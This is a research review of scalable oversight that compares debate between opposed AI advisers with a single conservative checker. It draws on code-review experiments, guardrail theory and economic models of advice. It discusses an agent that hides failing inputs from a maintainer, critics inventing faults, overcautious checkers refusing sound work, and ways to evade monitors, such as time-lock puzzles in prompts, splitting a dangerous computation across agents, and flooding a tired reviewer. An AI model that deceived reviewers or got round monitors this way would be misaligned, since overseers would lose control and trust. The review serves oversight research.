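# Oversight by opposing-interest pairs versus a single conservative checker

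## The two designs and what they are meant to solve

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. For example, a person may have to accept or refuse a proposal, such as a mathematical proof or a change to a program, from a system that knows more than they do. In one design, two evaluators with opposite interests present their cases to a judge, the person or model that makes the final decision. In the other, a single cautious evaluator makes the decision and refuses any proposal it is not confident about. Researchers have mostly compared these designs with other alternatives rather than with each other, so good results for one seldom show that it beats the other.

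### A judge who knows less than the system

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how people can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a machine can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks people cannot perform but can still judge. For example, few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed. Supervision is harder when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second system might point out the flaw, but its objection may also be wrong in ways the person cannot see.

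Much of what AI agents now produce is this hard to judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an agent that completes a research project in quantitative social science, where even an expert would struggle to judge the full output directly. The volume of output adds to the difficulty. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who built an automated reviewer at OpenAI, warned in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding agents soon write more than people can review thoroughly.

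Suppose, as a running example, that an agent submits a patch, a small set of changes to a program, to fix a reported bug. The patch passes all the program's tests but mishandles one kind of input that they don't cover. The program's maintainer didn't write the patch and has no time to trace every consequence, but must either merge or reject it. Such patches are fairly common. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that of 14,446 patches that had passed the ordinary tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, 2,682 (18.6%) failed a stricter set of tests.

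Merging the faulty patch would be a false acceptance, which means approving a proposal that is harmful or wrong. Rejecting a sound patch would be a false rejection. A maintainer who rejects every patch never makes a false acceptance but is useless, so neither error rate means much without the other.

Shen and colleagues measured how often a single AI reviewer accepts wrong patches and rejects correct ones, using 90 patches to Django, a framework for building websites. At its high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches, nearly half, and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. The 25 may overstate the problem, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test checks behaviour that the bug report may not have specified. How much the reviewer helps depends on the share of incoming patches that are wrong. Taking the figures at face value, if one patch in six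 is wrong, 83.3% are correct without a reviewer, and 91.2% of those the reviewer accepts are correct. If half are wrong, only 67.5% of the accepted patches are correct.

Whether a missed bug or a false alarm does more harm depends on how the reviewer is used. For everyday use, Trębacz and colleagues preferred a reviewer that misses some bugs but raises fewer false alarms, because they found that programmers bypass a noisy one. For checks that supply the reward when training a coding model, they accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer bugs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give a reason for that second preference: rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while failing to reward a right one only withholds credit.

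The maintainer could ask the agent whether its patch works, but the agent may be biased. An adviser, meaning anyone who tries to influence the judge, is biased when it gains from a particular decision whether or not that decision is right. An agent whose training rewarded it for every merged patch is biased towards acceptance, and it can act on that bias without lying, for example by not mentioning an input on which the patch fails.

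### Two advisers with opposite rewards

An opposed pair uses one system's bias to counter another's. In the code case, the agent becomes the proposer, which writes and defends the patch, and a second system, the critic, looks for faults. The critic might report that the patched function deletes every record when it receives an empty list. The proposer might reply that an earlier line screens out empty lists. The maintainer can then focus on this dispute instead of searching the whole patch, and may be able to settle it by running the function once.

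Researchers call this arrangement debate. In the original version, from Irving and colleagues, two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

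The two advisers are opposed because of how they are rewarded. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both proposer and critic in front of a weaker judge model. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The proposer earned the share *r* of votes in its favour and the critic earned 1 − *r*, so six votes for the proposer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Apart from penalties for length and format, the game is "constant-sum", meaning that the two rewards always add up to 1 and one adviser gains exactly what the other loses. Subtracting one half from each reward would make the game zero-sum, like the one Irving and colleagues proposed, without changing how either adviser should play.

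Constant-sum rewards remove the incentive to collude, since the two advisers have no joint gain to share. But they do not make either adviser honest, because a critic earns as much by persuading the judge of an imaginary fault as by exposing a real one. The only safeguards against this are the proposer's reply and the judge's own ability to tell the difference.

Some experiments with a proposer and a critic do not make the two strict opponents. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer's answer if it found nothing wrong, so both could win or both could lose. Their critic is closer to a second reviewer than to an opponent. Results from such a design are better evidence of what an independent critique can add than of what opposed rewards add.

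### One checker with the power to refuse

A conservative checker decides alone and refuses whenever it is not confident enough that a proposal is safe or correct. In a simple version from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a predictive system estimates the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the checker would refuse a patch it considered 98% likely to be harmless.

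A later formal treatment, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), describes a guardrail that compares the risk of releasing an output with the risk of abstaining. It withholds the output if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by a chosen amount α or more. For a probability of harm *p*, the log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If releasing a patch would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, so a guardrail with α set at 0.5 would withhold it. Designers are to set α low enough to allow for errors in the estimates.

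Refusing can itself be dangerous. For example, rejecting a patch for a security hole leaves the hole open. According to the same paper, the threshold needs separate analysis in such cases, and an agent needs a conservative default action to fall back on when the proposed one looks riskier.

A checker can also build confidence by repeated testing. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a procedure for a person who questions one model about one claim. The person accepts the claim only after enough checks have succeeded, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or the allotted rounds run out. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. As an invented example, if a faulty patch passes any one check with probability 0.7, a sound patch passes with probability 0.95, and the checks are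 independent, then a single check accepts 70% of faulty patches and rejects 5% of sound ones. Requiring ten passes in a row lowers false acceptance to about 3% but raises false rejection to about 40%.

Single checkers are already in use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that approves or denies a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work without asking. Within OpenAI, the checker approved about 99% of these requests. Most of them were mundane, so the high approval rate does not by itself show that the checker is lax. It denied 90.3% of artificial test cases of overeager behaviour, such as weakening security settings or doing something irreversible.

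An opposed pair can use advisers whom nobody trusts, as long as the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one. A conservative checker needs no judge at the moment of decision, but the outcome then depends on the checker's own estimate of the risk and on whoever chose the threshold.

### What an opposed pair has to beat

Two opposed advisers need a judge to make the decision. Their value depends on the alternative, which could be a judge with no adviser, a judge with a single advocate, or a cautious checker that takes over the decision from the judge and can veto.

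The judge alone uses the fewest resources of these, but the term can refer to two different tests. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had judge models answer questions with no help from a stronger model, and compared their accuracy with that of judges who had read a debate. In the training experiment of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the unaided judge had an easier start because it read the proposer's solution and lacked only the critic. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead compared each judge's answer after a debate with the same judge's belief before it. Researchers doing mathematical work on debate also start with the judge alone, ask what one system offering a checkable answer would add, and then add an opponent.

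In the experimental literature, consultancy is a setup in which a single advocate argues for one answer and a judge, who in many versions may ask questions, decides. Ordinary use of AI looks much like this. A maintainer who reads a coding agent's patch together with the agent's explanation of why it works is in a consultancy, and Zhang and colleagues note that the same is true whenever a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer.

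How debate compares with consultancy depends heavily on who chooses the answer the consultant argues for. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter chooses it, usually so that the consultant argues for the right answer in half of the cases and the wrong one in the other half. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses. A judge who always believed an assigned consultant would be right half of the time, however capable the model. If an open consultant is right on 90% of questions, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. A debate that leaves its judge 75% accurate would therefore look better than assigned consultancy but worse than open consultancy.

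Kenton, Siegel and colleagues chose the even split to imitate a worst case in which human feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and they concede that it is probably a weak baseline. They also looked at open consultancy, which Elasky and colleagues made their main comparison. Carro and colleagues used assigned consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concerns people advised by an open consultant, with or without further aid, and includes no opposed pair. Economic models of advice mostly belong here too, because they analyse the effect of adding a second biased adviser. Research on devil's advocates and red teams tends to compare groups with an appointed opponent to groups without one.

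Direct evidence is scarcest for the cautious checker with a veto. Shen and colleagues tested lone reviewers but no debates. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) let the degree of caution adjust automatically as a coding agent worked, reasoning that too little permits unsafe actions and too much paralyses the agent. However, they pooled the scores of several overseers and had no opposed pair for comparison. None of these experiments tested a debate and a conservative checker on the same proposals, so anyone choosing between the two has to combine results from different tasks, judges and measures of success.

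The closest comparison comes from the study of courts. In an adversarial procedure, the opposing parties gather the evidence and argue before a judge; in an inquisitorial one, a neutral official investigates. Parisi (2000), in *Rent-Seeking through Litigation*, identifies the adversarial system with the common law tradition and the inquisitorial with civil law, and treats the choice between them as a matter of degree. Economists who have modelled the two disagree about which works better. Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, favours hearing both parties, while Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither regime dominates. An arbitrator who investigates and then rules alone is much like a single checker, but is neutral and may count both kinds of error equally, whereas a conservative checker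 is designed to lean towards refusal. Models of courts are therefore much more relevant to who should gather the evidence than to how much certainty to require before approval.

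## How a single conservative checker works, and what caution costs

A conservative checker's threshold for refusal should depend on what each outcome is worth. Suppose that merging a sound patch gains B, merging a harmful one loses L, and refusing changes nothing. If the patch is harmful with probability *p*, merging it is worth (1 − *p*)B − *p*L on average. This is negative when *p* is greater than B/(B + L), so the checker should refuse above that level. With L = 99 and B = 1, the threshold is 1%.

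Under this rule the checker makes many false rejections to avoid a few false acceptances. If 100 patches each have a 2% chance of being harmful, the checker refuses them all, although about 98 are sound. That is still the better policy, because merging them all would gain 98 from the sound patches and lose 198 from the harmful ones.

Someone has to decide how heavily to penalize each outcome. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, set the penalties for coding agents whose riskier actions go to a person for approval. Stopping any action, safe or forbidden, carries a penalty of 1, and letting a forbidden action run carries a penalty of 50. If every action is either safe or forbidden, the guard should stop an action once the chance that it is forbidden passes 2%. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio rather than measuring it, and people who tolerate more risk would choose a different one. Turan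 had language models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Of 125 proposed actions, the pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 safe and the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

Refusing also does harm when it leaves a security hole open. If that harm is D, the threshold rises to (B + D)/(B + L). With D = 9 and the other values as before, the checker should tolerate a 10% risk instead of 1%. Once D reaches L, it should never refuse. A checker that ignores D will be too strict when delay is dangerous. Most of the guarantees below assume that there is a safe alternative to the proposed action, such as doing nothing or handing over to a trusted person.

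### Allowing for a wrong estimate

The threshold rule is only as good as the estimate of *p*. If the true risk is 5% and the checker estimates 0.5%, it approves, and each such approval loses 4 on average. The available data often fit several theories of what a patch will do, and these theories may imply different risks.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate the problem by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their risk estimates amounts to a vote, and the correct member may be outvoted. But the highest estimate is at least as high as the correct member's, so a checker that acts on the highest estimate never underestimates the risk.

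In practice some theories are more plausible than others. Suppose a checker has four theories about a patch, with these invented figures:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2% | 20% |

The probability-weighted average risk is 0.56%, so a checker with a 1% threshold would approve the patch. A checker that uses the worst-case risk of 20% would refuse it.

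If the probabilities in the second column are right, the average is a better guide than the worst case, and refusing loses value on average. Worst-case reasoning is for situations where those probabilities may be wrong, for example because the checker started from a poor guess about which theories were likely. It requires only that the true theory be among those the checker considers. However, for almost any action, someone can invent a theory in which it ends in disaster, so the checker needs a rule for which theories are plausible enough to count.

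### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes a conservative rule for an agent that chooses its own actions. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world-models, which are programs that predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get after each action. It selects world-models from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever selected model is worst for that plan, and picks the plan with the highest score.

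An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's estimated value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers to the mentor whenever all its available plans have a worst-case value of zero.

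The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as the deletion of a company's production database. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause the event. The designers don't need to define the event or even be able to recognise it.

The proof uses an imaginary copy of the true world that matches it until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. Before the event, no observation can distinguish the copy from the true world, so the copy keeps a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's probability. If β is high enough, the copy is among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers.

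If *w* is the probability the agent initially assigned to the true world-model, this protection lasts for the agent's whole life with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*). This can require extreme pessimism. With *w* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.1, a β of 95% gives no guarantee, and 99% safety requires a β of 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter propose letting the mentor act first for a while, so that the agent has learned a good deal about the world, and *w* is larger, when it takes over.

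For the guarantee to hold, the true world must be among the agent's models, and detecting the event must not take more computation than those models allow. The true rewards must also stay above zero, so that only imagined worlds contain the zero-reward disaster. To conclude that a catastrophe will probably never happen, we must also trust the mentor not to cause it. The agent is an idealisation, because the full calculation is feasible only with a very simple set of models. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its chance of deferring falls towards zero, but they put no limit on how long either takes.

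The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid being the first to delete a database may also wait for the mentor to try a useful new tool first. It can still outperform the mentor in familiar situations. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

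### A guardrail for another system's actions

Bengio and colleagues adapted this approach to a checker that approves or blocks another system's actions. Their simpler result assumes that the data are independent draws from one unchanging source. The checker multiplies each theory's probability given the data by the chance of harm that theory implies. After enough data, the theory with the highest product implies a chance of harm at least as high as the true one. The result does not specify how much data is enough, and an agent that learns as it acts does not produce independent data.

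The second result drops the independence assumption and adds a parameter α. The checker ranks its theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. In the table above, the third theory has a probability of 8% out of a running total of 98%, a share of about 8.2%, and the fourth has 2% out of 100%. With α at 5%, the checker drops the fourth theory, puts the risk at 0.5% and approves the patch. With α at 1%, it keeps all four theories and refuses the patch.

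Suppose the designers will accept a probability of at most δ that the checker's worst-case estimate ever falls below the true risk. They can meet this limit by setting α below δ times the prior probability that the checker assigned to the true theory. But they don't know which theory is true, so they generally don't know how small α must be. If the checker assigned the true theory a prior probability of zero, no value of α can guarantee the limit.

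To measure the downside of this caution, Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chose among ten arms of a slot machine for up to 25 turns. The payouts depended on a hidden setting with 1,024 possible values. If a payout exceeded a certain limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeded a threshold C. If it blocked all ten arms, the episode also ended.

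Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near zero blocked almost everything, even at lenient values of C, so both explosions and reward were rare. With α near 1, it blocked little, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires an α below about 0.00005, because all 1,024 settings were equally likely at the start. In this test, then, the values of α that came with a strong guarantee left the agent able to do little.

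A threshold on the risk of each action can also allow a high total risk over many actions. Bengio and colleagues gave one guardrail the true theory, so it made no estimation errors, but it still let through many explosions when the threshold C was 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of an explosion. Even at 1% per turn, the chance is 22%.

More data usually rules out false theories, so the checker rejects fewer harmless actions. But Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the system, but they leave open how much overcaution would hamper it.

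### A checker with no stake in the outcome

These guarantees assume that the checker reports its estimates honestly. A judge who hears one interested adviser can allow for its interest, but nobody can do this for a checker that decides alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore proposes a checker with no goals of its own, called Scientist AI. It would generate theories that explain its data, estimate the probability of answers to questions, and keep no memory from one question to the next.

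Scientist AI would supply the estimates for the threshold guardrail described earlier. A safety rule such as "do not damage user data" can mean several things, so the system would first work out the plausible interpretations and then estimate the probability that an action violates at least one of them. It could pass unclear cases to people, and it would reject questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises, because its answers to those could be arbitrary. The plan is to adapt existing language models to this task in the short term, and later to train a system from scratch to avoid the human-like goals that a model might pick up by imitating people.

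Under the proposal, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, since a more capable system might find ways around it. The proposal does not prove that even such a guardrail would be safe against an agent that hides its goals, and it calls for more research on this.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses the narrower question of whether training could produce a predictor that pursues hidden goals. Training never rewards a disinterested predictor for what its predictions bring about. Developers may train it to predict the consequences of an action, but they must not reward it for pleasing users or choose between versions by how well things turned out after release. Its training data also separate facts from claims. If a web page states that a library is secure, that counts as evidence that somebody made the claim, and the predictor still has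 to work out whether the library is secure.

The main theorem limits the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it, even with a guardrail, would raise the log-odds of some specified harm by more than an acceptable amount compared with always abstaining. The proof sorts predictors into bands with similar scores on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let *K* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most *K* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *K* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

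The formula is simple algebra, so the case for safety rests on the claim that *K* and *R* are small. The paper argues that *R* is small because a serious catastrophe would require the predictor to underestimate risk on many occasions in a coordinated way, and few possible patterns of error would do that. It argues that *K* is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. Researchers can't calculate either number in practice. They could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones, but finding none would not prove that dangerous predictors are rare.

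One objection is that a predictor might have information about a danger without reporting it. The paper replies that the predictor has to support its estimates with explicit statements, whose probabilities feed into the final answer, so a false explanation should make it less accurate. The paper concedes that a belief the predictor can't put into words could escape this test.

Even an honest predictor might miss a danger that its data do not reveal. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes or errors caused by inputs designed to mislead the predictor, such as a faulty patch that a coding agent has written to look safe. Nor does a limit on each decision guarantee that the total risk is acceptable. Suppose that ten approvals each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4. A guardrail with a limit of 0.5 per decision would allow all ten, but if the increases add up, together they would raise the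 chance of harm from 0.1% to about 5%. The paper leaves the relation between single decisions and the total risk to be established for each deployment.

### Harm that a filter cannot detect

Deliberate concealment can defeat a checker even in principle. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no filter can pick out the prompts that lead to harmful output if the filter runs much faster than the model. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic method of hiding a message so that reading it takes a set amount of computation. An attacker puts a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, then encodes the puzzle in the choice between equally natural ways of wording an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not, so it cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

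Ball and colleagues' second theorem concerns filters that inspect a model's output. It shows that for any model, another model of similar speed could produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. This holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model. Both theorems assume that time-lock puzzles exist, and the second also assumes that harm is hard to recognise from the output itself.

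Ball and colleagues require a prompt filter to accept innocent prompts, which rules out a filter that blocks hidden harm by refusing everything. Their theorems therefore show that no filter can keep both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals low in these cases. When harmful and harmless proposals look the same, a checker can accept both or refuse both, so a conservative one would have to refuse a great deal of innocent work.

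Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but reply that seemingly artificial weaknesses have later led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. They also apply their argument to Scientist AI. Making the guardrail as capable as the agent might avoid the theorem about fast prompt filters, but not the one about outputs. They also ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if such a capable and trustworthy system existed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* answers in part that companies may build and deploy such agents anyway.

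*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) makes another argument, about guardrails that inspect programs before an agent runs them. The paper counts a program as dangerous if it behaves exactly like a given dangerous program, even if its code is different. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that no algorithm can always decide whether a program is dangerous in this sense. A guardrail that blocks every dangerous program must therefore also block some safe ones. A list of banned programs fails because there are infinitely many ways to rewrite each one. A list of approved tools can also fail if it includes an interpreter, a tool that runs other programs, because the agent can give it the dangerous program as data.

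Because real computers have limited time and memory, the problem is solvable in principle, but it is still not solvable in practice. Franco and Gershenson show that a verifier that can only observe an agent's responses may have to examine every context the agent could reach. If a context has 100 entries and each can take two values, there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible contexts. In the worst case, reading the agent's code does not remove the difficulty.

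Checking agents one at a time may also miss dangers that come from the agents acting together. An agent that only sends messages and an agent that runs a dangerous program only when it receives a certain message are each safe alone, but may be dangerous together. Two agents can also each run a harmless half of a dangerous computation, so a monitor that checks only one of them finds nothing wrong.

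Franco and Gershenson conclude that complete verification is impossible, but they do not rule out safe agents. A conservative checker can give up completeness by refusing whatever it cannot establish to be safe, which causes some false rejections. The guarantee of Bengio and colleagues is also compatible with the impossibility result, since it allows for false rejections and a small probability of failure.

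Current guardrails make many errors even without such obstacles. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested models that judge the actions of agents using desktop software. The best model correctly classified 79.9% of 324 actions as allowed, irrelevant to the task or unsafe. They then gave an agent 45 ordinary tasks in which a tempting shortcut would cause harm, for example by overwriting files. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. Adding the best guardrail did not reduce the number of safe completions, but it lowered the number of unsafe ones only to 15.

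### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A checker can reduce false rejections by referring doubtful cases to a person, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does with its mentor. This works only if the person has time to consider each case properly. In Turan's test, a language model scored the risk of the 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. To catch every dangerous action, the guard had to send nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer as well.

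Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. The table shows how many dangerous actions got past both the guard and the reviewer.

| Cases before the reviewer tires | Share of actions escalated at the safest setting | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed when escalating everything |
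|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in all three cases, because the reviewer used up attention on safe actions. This result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, which Turan did not test on people. Real reviewers may tire faster or slower, and they also make mistakes when fresh. A checker that refuses doubtful actions avoids tiring the reviewer, but it makes the false rejections that the reviewer was there to prevent.

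An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a reviewer who tires after 25 cases, Turan compared a strict guard that escalated 88% of routine actions with a lenient one that escalated 26%. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against the strict guard and never against the lenient one. The attack began to succeed against the lenient guard at about 100 harmless actions, and at about 110 it succeeded 10% of the time. With about 250, it succeeded roughly 80% of the time against either guard.

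## Opposed advisers whose claims cost nothing to make

A judge who cannot check a proposal can still learn something from an adviser with a stake in the decision. Economists study how much the judge can learn using models of "cheap talk", where messages are free to send and the judge cannot verify them. This is the hardest setting for an opposed pair, because the only risk a lying adviser faces is what its opponent may say in reply.

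### What one biased adviser reveals

Most of this work extends the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a maintainer must decide what share of users receive a patch on the first day. The best share θ, called the "state", is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An adviser knows θ and sends the maintainer a message. The maintainer then chooses a share *y* and loses (*y* − θ)², while the adviser loses (*y* − θ − *b*)². The number *b* is the adviser's bias. If *b* = 1/12, the adviser always wants a share about 8 percentage points above the best one.

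If the maintainer took the adviser's number at face value, the adviser would add 1/12 to θ. If the maintainer subtracted 1/12 to compensate, the adviser would add 2/12, and so on. Exact numbers therefore can't be trusted, but a coarser report can. The adviser could say "low" when θ is below 1/3 and "high" otherwise. The maintainer's best choices are then the midpoints, 1/6 after "low" and 2/3 after "high". When θ is 1/3, the adviser wants 5/12, which is halfway between them, so it has no preference. Below 1/3 it prefers 1/6, and above 1/3 it prefers 2/3, so it has no reason to misreport.

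This is an equilibrium because nobody gains by behaving differently and the judge interprets each message correctly. The judge's average loss is 1/36 (0.028), compared with 1/12 (0.083) for a judge who heard nothing and so chose 1/2.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only which interval contains the state. A larger bias allows fewer intervals. With a bias of 1/12 there can be at most two, and with a bias of 1/4 or more there is only one, so the adviser conveys nothing.

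There is always an equilibrium in which the judge ignores every message. Advisers then have no reason to make their messages informative, and the judge is right to ignore uninformative messages. Adding advisers doesn't remove this equilibrium. Results about cheap talk therefore mostly concern how much a judge could learn, without guaranteeing that the judge will learn it.

### Adding an adviser with the opposite bias

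*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second adviser who also knows the state and speaks after hearing the first. In one example, the advisers' biases are +1/12 and −1/12. Alone, the upward-biased adviser splits the range at 1/3, and the downward-biased adviser splits it at 2/3. Either way, the judge loses 0.028 on average. Together, the advisers can split the range at 2/9 and 7/9, which cuts the average loss to 0.016.

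The judge does this by believing each adviser when it speaks against its own bias. If the upward-biased adviser says that the state is low, the judge chooses 1/9. If the downward-biased adviser says that it is high, the judge chooses 8/9. If neither speaks against its bias, the judge chooses 1/2. When θ is 2/9, the upward-biased adviser wants 11/36, which is halfway between 1/9 and 1/2, so it is willing to admit to any state below 2/9. By the same reasoning, the downward-biased adviser is willing to admit to any state above 7/9.

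A judge can learn much more by letting the first adviser name an exact number and the second challenge it. The judge must then decide which challenges to believe. In Krishna and Morgan's solution, the judge supposes that the first adviser's number is right and asks whether the second adviser would then gain from having its own number adopted. If so, the challenge is self-serving and the judge ignores it. If not, the judge adopts the second number.

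Suppose the true state is 0.50, and the downward-biased adviser speaks first and honestly reports 0.50. The second adviser would like 0.58, but any challenge between 0.50 and 0.67 would fail the judge's test as self-serving. A challenge of 0.67 or more would pass, but it would be at least as far from 0.58 as 0.50 is, so the second adviser may as well agree. If the first adviser instead reports 0.45, only challenges between 0.45 and 0.62 are self-serving. The second adviser can then propose 0.62, which is close to what it wants, and the judge will adopt it. The first adviser wanted to lower the decision, but its lie raised it from 0.50 to 0.62.

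To deter such lies, the second adviser must be able to propose a number 1/6 higher than the first adviser's, which is impossible when the first number is above 5/6. The judge can therefore learn the exact state when it is below 5/6, but otherwise learns only that it is higher. Krishna and Morgan proved that when each adviser speaks once, in turn, no equilibrium reveals the exact state in every case.

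| Advisers | What the judge can learn | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.083 |
| +1/12 alone | Whether the state is above 1/3 | 0.028 |
| −1/12 alone | Whether the state is above 2/3 | 0.028 |
| Both, each believed only against its bias | Whether the state is below 2/9, above 7/9 or in between | 0.016 |
| Both, with the test for self-serving challenges | The exact state up to 5/6 | 0.0004 |

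The order of speaking matters because the judge applies the test to the last speaker. If that adviser's bias is *b*, the judge can't learn the exact state within a stretch of length 2|*b*| at one end of the range. Krishna and Morgan call an adviser with a bias of 1/2 or more in either direction an "extremist", and if an extremist speaks last, that stretch covers the whole range. For example, an adviser with a bias of −0.6 would reveal nothing alone. If it speaks first and an adviser with a bias of +1/12 speaks last, the judge can learn every state up to 5/6. In the reverse order, the judge does no better than by listening to the milder adviser alone.

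The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), shows that a rebuttal can close the remaining gap. Suppose the downward-biased adviser, with bias *b*₁, speaks first and third, and the upward-biased adviser, with bias *b*₂, speaks second. If the opening claim is low, the judge tests the second adviser's challenge, which works for states up to 1 − 2|*b*₂|. If the opening claim is high, the judge lets the second adviser state a value and tests the first adviser's rebuttal, which works for states above 2|*b*₁|. Full revelation is possible if |*b*₁| + |*b*₂| is at most 1/2, because the two ranges then cover every state.

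### Two advisers with the same bias

In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second adviser adds nothing if both lean the same way. When the first exaggerates, the second also likes the claim and has no reason to correct it. In one of their examples, the biases are 1/40 and 1/9. The milder adviser alone can split the range at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, leaving a loss of 0.008. With both advisers, the equilibrium in the example splits the range at about 0.006, 0.12 and 0.34, leaving a loss of 0.025. Other equilibria with both may do better, but none beats the best equilibrium with the milder adviser alone.

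This depends on the second adviser hearing the first. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, points out that if two upward-biased advisers report privately at the same time, the judge can adopt the lower report. Raising one report then has no effect, and lowering it hurts the adviser who does so. Both may as well tell the truth, and the judge learns everything they know. But the two could agree beforehand to exaggerate together, and neither would lose by keeping to the agreement.

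Opposed advisers can also reveal the state fully when they report simultaneously, under the same condition that |*b*₁| + |*b*₂| be at most 1/2. But Battaglini considers these equilibria implausible because they rely on beliefs chosen to punish liars. Honest advisers who both know the state never disagree, so the model allows the judge any belief after a disagreement. If each adviser has even a small chance of observing the wrong state, honest advisers sometimes disagree, and the judge has to interpret their disagreement on the evidence. Battaglini shows that no fully revealing equilibrium then survives if both biases are large enough.

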